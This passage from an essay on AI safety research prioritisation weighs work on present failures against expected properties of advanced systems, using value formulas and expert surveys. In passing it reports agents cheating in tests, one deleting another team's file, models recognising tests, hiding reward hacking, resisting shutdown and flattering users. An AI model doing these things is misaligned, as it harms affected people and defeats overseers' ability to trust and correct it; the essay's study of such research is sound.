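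Low rates are also hard to interpret. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a test by the safety company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that was meant to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. Gemini's score is clear evidence of a problem, but Astra's could mean either that it rarely cheats or that it often recognises a test. If it often recognises tests, it might cheat more on serious tasks than its score suggests. Researchers could find out more by suppressing Astra's awareness of tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

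### What makes a stand-in more credible

A proxy, like a trend, is more convincing if researchers know what causes the present behaviour and expect the cause to remain. For example, they know that training on human approval encourages flattery, and they expect such training to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted. Researchers can fix that with a clearer prompt, but the fix teaches them little about a system that has the goal of keeping itself running.

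The experiment should also reproduce whatever will make the later problem difficult. Sandwiching does this by using supervisors who know less than the model. Google DeepMind's team suggests a similar restriction for researchers who study a model's internal activity. These researchers could agree not to read the model's answers and to show them only to a weaker model.

At least one measure of success should be independent of the method. In Google's training run, the penalty acted on the model's reasoning, but researchers could also check its solutions for signs of hacking. Without that check, they could not have told whether the model had stopped hacking or was only hiding it. It also helps if the people who build a method don't know what the final test contains, because then they can't adjust the method to suit it.

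The most direct check is to leave a method unchanged and try it on the next model that comes out. Suppose it has worked on three successive generations, and nobody knows anything else about its chances. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such cases, gives

chance of working on the next generation = (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 80%

The chance that it will work on all of the next three generations is 4 ÷ 7, or about 57%. These figures depend on every generation being the same kind of trial. Someone who accepts the continuity assumption can use them as a rough guide, but someone who expects a sharp left turn should put the chances lower.

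A safety method's failures on today's models probably carry over to later models better than its successes do. If a monitor misses a clumsy deception by a present model, it will probably miss a skilful one by a later model. The main exceptions are methods that use AI to supervise other AI. These may start to work once the supervising model is good enough, so those that fail today are worth trying again on the next generation.

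## How should effort be divided, and what decides it in practice?

A researcher can compare a task chosen under the property rule with one chosen under the impact rule by estimating how much harm each would prevent. The impact formula gives this estimate for a present failure. For an expected property, the estimate has four factors, one of which is the chance of transfer:

value = stakes × probability that the property matters × probability of transfer × share of the risk removed

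The stakes are the harm that advanced systems would do if they had the property and nobody dealt with it. The property matters if advanced systems will have it and it would cause that harm. The last factor is how much of the risk the project would remove if its results held for them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the stakes are a billion units, where one unit is again the harm that one fake citation does. There is a 10% chance that the property matters and a 5% chance that the results transfer, and the project would then remove 0.1% of the risk. Its value is

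1,000,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 5,000

The self-harm project in the earlier worked example removed 8,000 units a year. If it does so for five years, its value is 40,000, or eight times as much. With the other figures unchanged, the property task does better only if the probability of transfer is above 40%.

### How much the answer depends on guesses

Nobody has measured any of these factors for advanced systems. Reasonable people could hold any of the values in this table, which fixes the stakes at a billion units throughout.

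| Factor | Cautious guess | Example above | Hopeful guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the property matters | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Probability of transfer | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Value of the task | 30 | 5,000 | 1,500,000 |

The hopeful total is 50,000 times the cautious one. Few people would be cautious or hopeful about everything, but changing one estimate can be enough to put the property task ahead. For example, if the share of the risk removed is 1% instead of 0.1%, the task's value rises to 50,000.

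The stakes matter even more. If one death counts as 10,000 units, a billion units is 100,000 deaths. Human extinction would be about 8 billion deaths, or 80 trillion units, and the same task would be worth 400 million units. It would then be worth more than the self-harm project even if the chance of transfer were only slightly above one in 200,000. Many people distrust a calculation whose result depends on such a small probability, especially when nobody can tell whether it is one in 200,000 or one in 2 million.

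The value of the present task is also partly a guess, because it assumes that the failure would otherwise have lasted five years. If the company would have fixed it after one year, the present task is worth only 8,000 units, and the property task is worth more if its chance of transfer is above 8%.

The formula is more useful for comparing two tasks on the same property, because the stakes and the probability that the property matters are then the same for both. Suppose one project on test recognition has a 5% chance of transfer and would then remove 0.1% of the risk, while another has a 20% chance and would then remove 0.05%. The second is worth twice as much, however likely or bad one thinks extinction is.

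A field can also divide its researchers between problems. Suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers on a problem does the same amount of good. One more researcher then adds half as much to a group of 20 as to a group of 10, and the best division is in proportion to the value of the first project on each problem. If that value is 40,000 for the present failure and 5,000 for the property, a field of 90 people should put 80 on the failure and 10 on the property. The assumption is rough, but each added researcher probably does contribute less as a group grows, so a field should usually divide its effort even when each person in it has to choose one problem.

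### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

People who set research priorities often replace these numbers with three cruder judgements. Importance is how much solving a problem would matter. Neglectedness is how little work the problem would get without the added effort, and tractability is how much progress a given amount of effort is likely to produce. In an appendix to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues score 12 problems from 1 to 3 on each. The table shows six of them.

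| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing unusual inputs and new kinds of misuse | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Using machine learning to defend against hacking | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding backdoors and unexpected abilities in models | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stopping models from exploiting flawed measures of success | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Making models withstand adversarial examples | 2 | 1 | 2 |
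| Using AI to help people reason about what they value | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A problem scores even 1 for importance only if progress on it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so fake citations would probably not qualify. It scores 3 if it bears directly on the more plausible permanent catastrophes. A problem scores 1 for neglectedness if it is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and 1 for tractability if a large effort would probably achieve little yet, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to think about the problem.

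Hendrycks and colleagues don't combine the scores. Multiplying them would give the first two problems in the table the highest score of the 12 (18 each) and adversarial examples the lowest (4). But multiplying makes sense only if a 3 is three times as good as a 1, and nothing in the definitions supports that.

The scores also go out of date. In 2021 there was very little research on using deep learning for computer security. Companies and governments now regularly test models' hacking abilities, so the defensive work might get a lower neglectedness score today. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if everyone followed the table, the neglected problems would suddenly become crowded. They add that a popular problem can have a neglected part, such as defending against attacks that nobody has foreseen. They also say that newcomers may do more good on a popular problem with clear next steps than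 on one where experts are stuck.

Another table in the appendix marks which risks each problem is relevant to. All 12 problems are marked for future risks and for at least one near-term risk. If these marks are right, work on any of the problems could help with both present and advanced systems, although the marks don't show how much it would help either.

### What a survey of experts found

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists for their judgements about 105 areas of technical research. They invited 515 researchers, many of them authors of key papers in these areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants rated only areas they knew, by saying on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements:

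- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers then calculated

promise = average importance × average tractability

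The highest possible score is 25. These were the top six areas, with the number of people who rated each in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
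| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The ranking could easily change. If one more person had given the top area a 3 for importance, its average would have fallen to 4.5, putting it joint fourth. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. Participants may also have favoured their own fields, which the researchers couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. They recommend treating the results as a rough guide.

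Most of the top areas involve preparing for dangerous abilities, which fits the property rule, but the survey's wording may have encouraged this result. A participant could easily read "severe harm" as a single disaster, in which case a million small harms would not count. O'Brien and colleagues also left out policy and other non-technical work, which Li and colleagues had recommended for many present harms.

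The budget affects the ranking too. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and what they can do with it, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Protecting the supply chain of AI software and hardware scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger, longer programmes, which governments are well placed to fund. A funder with $100 million and ten years might therefore rank the areas differently.

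The survey has no separate score for neglectedness. The tractability question covers part of it, because an extra $10 million usually buys less in a crowded area. But participants could agree that the money would produce good work even if an AI company was about to fund the same work.

### Would companies do the work anyway?

Companies have a commercial reason to fix failures their customers notice, so an outside researcher who fixes one may mostly save the company money. If so, the failures the impact rule ranks highest could be poor choices for outside researchers.

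Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, used similar reasoning in a 2020 post that scored ten existing research areas. Critch's goal was to prevent human extinction from AI or anything comparably bad. The table shows five of the areas, with scores out of 10 that Critch describes as entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
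| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Robustness scores badly because technology companies must make their systems reliable before they can sell them. Critch thinks preference learning will never be short of researchers either, because advertisers have long wanted to know people's preferences.

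These scores don't consistently favour the property rule. Fairness research deals largely with present harm, yet it scores 6 for helpfulness, while preference learning, a part of AI alignment, scores 1. Critch values fairness research because it can show that companies are able to meet a public demand. A company can more easily dismiss a proposed law as unreasonable if the required technology is ten years away rather than one. Critch therefore recommends anticipating what governments will want to require of AI over the next 10 to 30 years and starting to publish solutions.

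### Does safety work speed up deployment?

Critch also thinks that progress in alignment brings forward the release of powerful systems, leaving less time to agree on international treaties. In a later post, *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch argues that no technical field, including alignment and safety, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. This argument counts against some work chosen under the property rule as well as work on visible failures.

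In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is not worth deploying, but a somewhat better aligned one does many useful things, so companies have a huge incentive to deploy it even though nobody can fully trust it. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, or one for every $125,000 the owner earns. Other people bear nearly all the risk.

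The effect of safety work on deployment speed depends on how companies decide when to release a model. If a company waits until its model fails in fewer than one of every 1,000 tasks, research that halves the failure rate brings the release forward, but the released model still fails about once in 1,000 tasks. If the company has instead fixed the release date, the same research halves the number of failures without making the release any earlier.

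Real companies probably do something in between. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests suggests that some releases depend on a threshold. But companies also compete on price, speed and ability, so they may release a model with a known weakness when they can't fix it soon. In that case, a researcher who finds a fix makes the product safer and also brings its release forward.

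Visible failures might also help by warning governments. Hendrycks and colleagues say that strong safety regulation almost always follows a catastrophe, and cite the saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood". Leaving some failures unfixed for this reason would be a reasonable bet only if governments were likely to respond well, and the people harmed in the meantime wouldn't have agreed to it. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to develop solutions early, so that regulators can demand more when they do act.

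### Harms that cost companies little

Companies have less reason to fix a failure when it harms people who aren't their customers. Li and colleagues found that most of the incidents they studied harmed someone other than the user. Victims of voice-cloning scams and students whose classmates make fake nude images of them are usually not customers of the companies that made the tools, so they can't punish those companies by taking their business elsewhere.

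Research spending seems to fit this pattern. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes uses and harms, and they report that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, says that major companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems while reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research. Companies may do work they don't publish, which could explain the small share of papers but would less easily explain the team cuts.

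Companies can also neglect failures that later cost them a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX as it hurried to keep up with competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

There is good evidence on the other side too. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within about three days, and its models' bad responses in difficult mental-health conversations fell sharply during the second half of 2025. Both problems affected the company's own users and had attracted bad publicity. Yet all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested still show ordinary sycophancy, perhaps because companies want satisfied users. So even when failures affect customers, companies fix some much faster than others.

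Work on expected properties isn't always neglected either. OpenAI employees helped develop the test for reward-seeking, and Anthropic studied models' recognition that they are being tested when this disrupted its own safety assessment. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that, to meet regulatory standards, a developer may prefer to understate a model's abilities, which would give the developer less reason to look for abilities the model is hiding.

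So a researcher can't judge neglectedness from whether a problem is present or expected. It is more useful to ask who loses money when the failure happens, how soon they will notice and whether they can fix it. The answers can go into the calculation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the company will fix the self-harm problem after one year and a 20% chance that it will leave it for five. The project is then worth

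0.8 × 8,000 + 0.2 × 40,000 = 14,400 units

The property task now comes out ahead if its chance of transfer is above 14.4%, assuming nobody else would do that work.

### Money, access and publication

Few researchers choose tasks by calculating anything like this. Most need a grant or an employer, and the funder has often already narrowed the choice, as Open Philanthropy did when it listed 21 areas that its $40 million would support. Of the 31 survey participants who favoured the areas concerned with dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented people. A funder can therefore change what the field works on without persuading anyone that a different problem is more important.

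Researchers' choices also depend on which models and data they can access. Without companies' usage data, an outsider who follows the impact rule may be unable to tell whether a remedy worked. Lack of access can also hinder research on an expected property if it appears only in the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies waive charges for poorly funded groups and let outsiders study models before release.

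Academic researchers also have to publish. On a crowded topic, another team is more likely to publish the same result first, but conferences and reviewers already accept that the topic matters. Hendrycks later explained in a co-written post that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was for an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post gives that risk as the reason to work on many of the same research areas and a few more. A paper's stated motive may therefore be a poor guide to why its authors chose the topic.

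### Do researchers choose the easy problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post, John Wentworth argues that most AI safety researchers work on problems because they are easy. He compares them to a drunk man who has lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

Wentworth explains this mainly as a selection effect. In the post's example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI models argue and a person judges them. He produces some small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him.

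If researchers leave hard problems faster than easy ones, a field can shift toward the easy ones even if nobody changes their mind about what matters. Suppose 100 people start on each of two problems, and each year 80% of those still on the hard one leave, compared with 20% on the easy one. After two years, 4 people are left on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one, so 94% of the remaining researchers work on the easy problem.

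Wentworth thinks companies select in a similar way. The head of an AI company might hear from one safety thinker whose views rule out a race to build general AI and another whose views might just permit it. The company then adopts the second thinker's views, or a version even friendlier to racing, as its safety strategy.

Wentworth also believes that many people flinch from a hard problem as soon as they see it, then find a reason to do something easier. They may say that solving a simpler version will still help, or that near-term AI will solve the rest. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who may see a way to begin on the hard problem, and letting them form a mostly separate community.

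Wentworth's selection model is plausible, and the expert survey gives it a little support. Eight participants rated eliciting latent knowledge at 4.25 for importance but 3.25 for tractability. Multiplying these gives a promise score of about 13.8, well below the 17 scored by the lowest area in the top 15. A funder who followed the ranking would move money away from it, as Wentworth describes. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since Wentworth accepts that easy problems could turn out to be the right ones under the model. The post assumes, without arguing for it, that most of the field has chosen badly.

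People also often solve a hard problem by solving a simpler version first. A sandwiching experiment can show that a proposed method fails even in an easier case, though it doesn't show how to supervise a system that knows more than everyone. Experts disagree about which hard problems are central to the field. Someone who refuses to leave a supposedly central problem may spend ten years on the wrong one, or on an approach that was never going to work.

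Recruiting smarter people would not be enough if funders continued to reward the same results, because even a talented physicist needs a salary and so has reason to produce what funders reward. Funders could instead support careful work that hasn't yet produced a paper, and ask people with quick results how those results would help with more capable systems. They would still have to distinguish a researcher who is making slow progress from one who is stuck. Alice could tell which she was after a few months, but someone reading her grant report would find it much harder.

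### Which tasks suit AI researchers?

AI systems can do part of safety research themselves, which could strengthen the preference for easily measured tasks. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* discusses which research directions people should speed up this way. The main risk it describes is that AI could produce a great deal of research that looks good but achieves little, because nobody knows what to measure. This could happen even if the AI was honest and ran every experiment properly.

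The post's example is interpretability research a few years ago, when good reconstruction scores hid slow progress, including for Google DeepMind's team. People eventually noticed, partly because other researchers pushed back. If AI agents had produced 100 times as many papers, the critics might not have kept up.

AI also speeds up some kinds of work more than others. A hundred agents can finish 100 separate week-long experiments in a week, but they still need ten weeks for ten week-long steps that each depend on the last. Agents will also take over a project sooner if people can split it into tasks that take hours instead of weeks. Many experiments on present models can be run in parallel and split into short tasks, while theoretical work often has to wait for one central idea.

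According to the post, AI companies will probably direct most of this labour, so a research direction also has to make sense to their staff. An obscure mathematical theory might be the best approach, but a company would be unlikely to assign most of its AI researchers to it. One commenter says it also matters whether people could create training data that would make an AI better at a particular problem.

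Automatic grading could favour tasks chosen under either rule. A program can check whether a legal citation matches a real case, and it can count how often a model cheats with and without a sign that it is being tested. For both projects, agents could try thousands of methods and keep the ones that score best. A higher score on the citation project is close to what courts want, but a higher score on the cheating project is valuable only if the test still resembles the problem expected in advanced systems.

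If agents will soon be able to run a project cheaply, a researcher who spends a year on it may add little, even if the project is important. The same researcher could add more by finding out which failures do unrecorded harm, or by checking whether a popular proxy task still measures what it is meant to measure.
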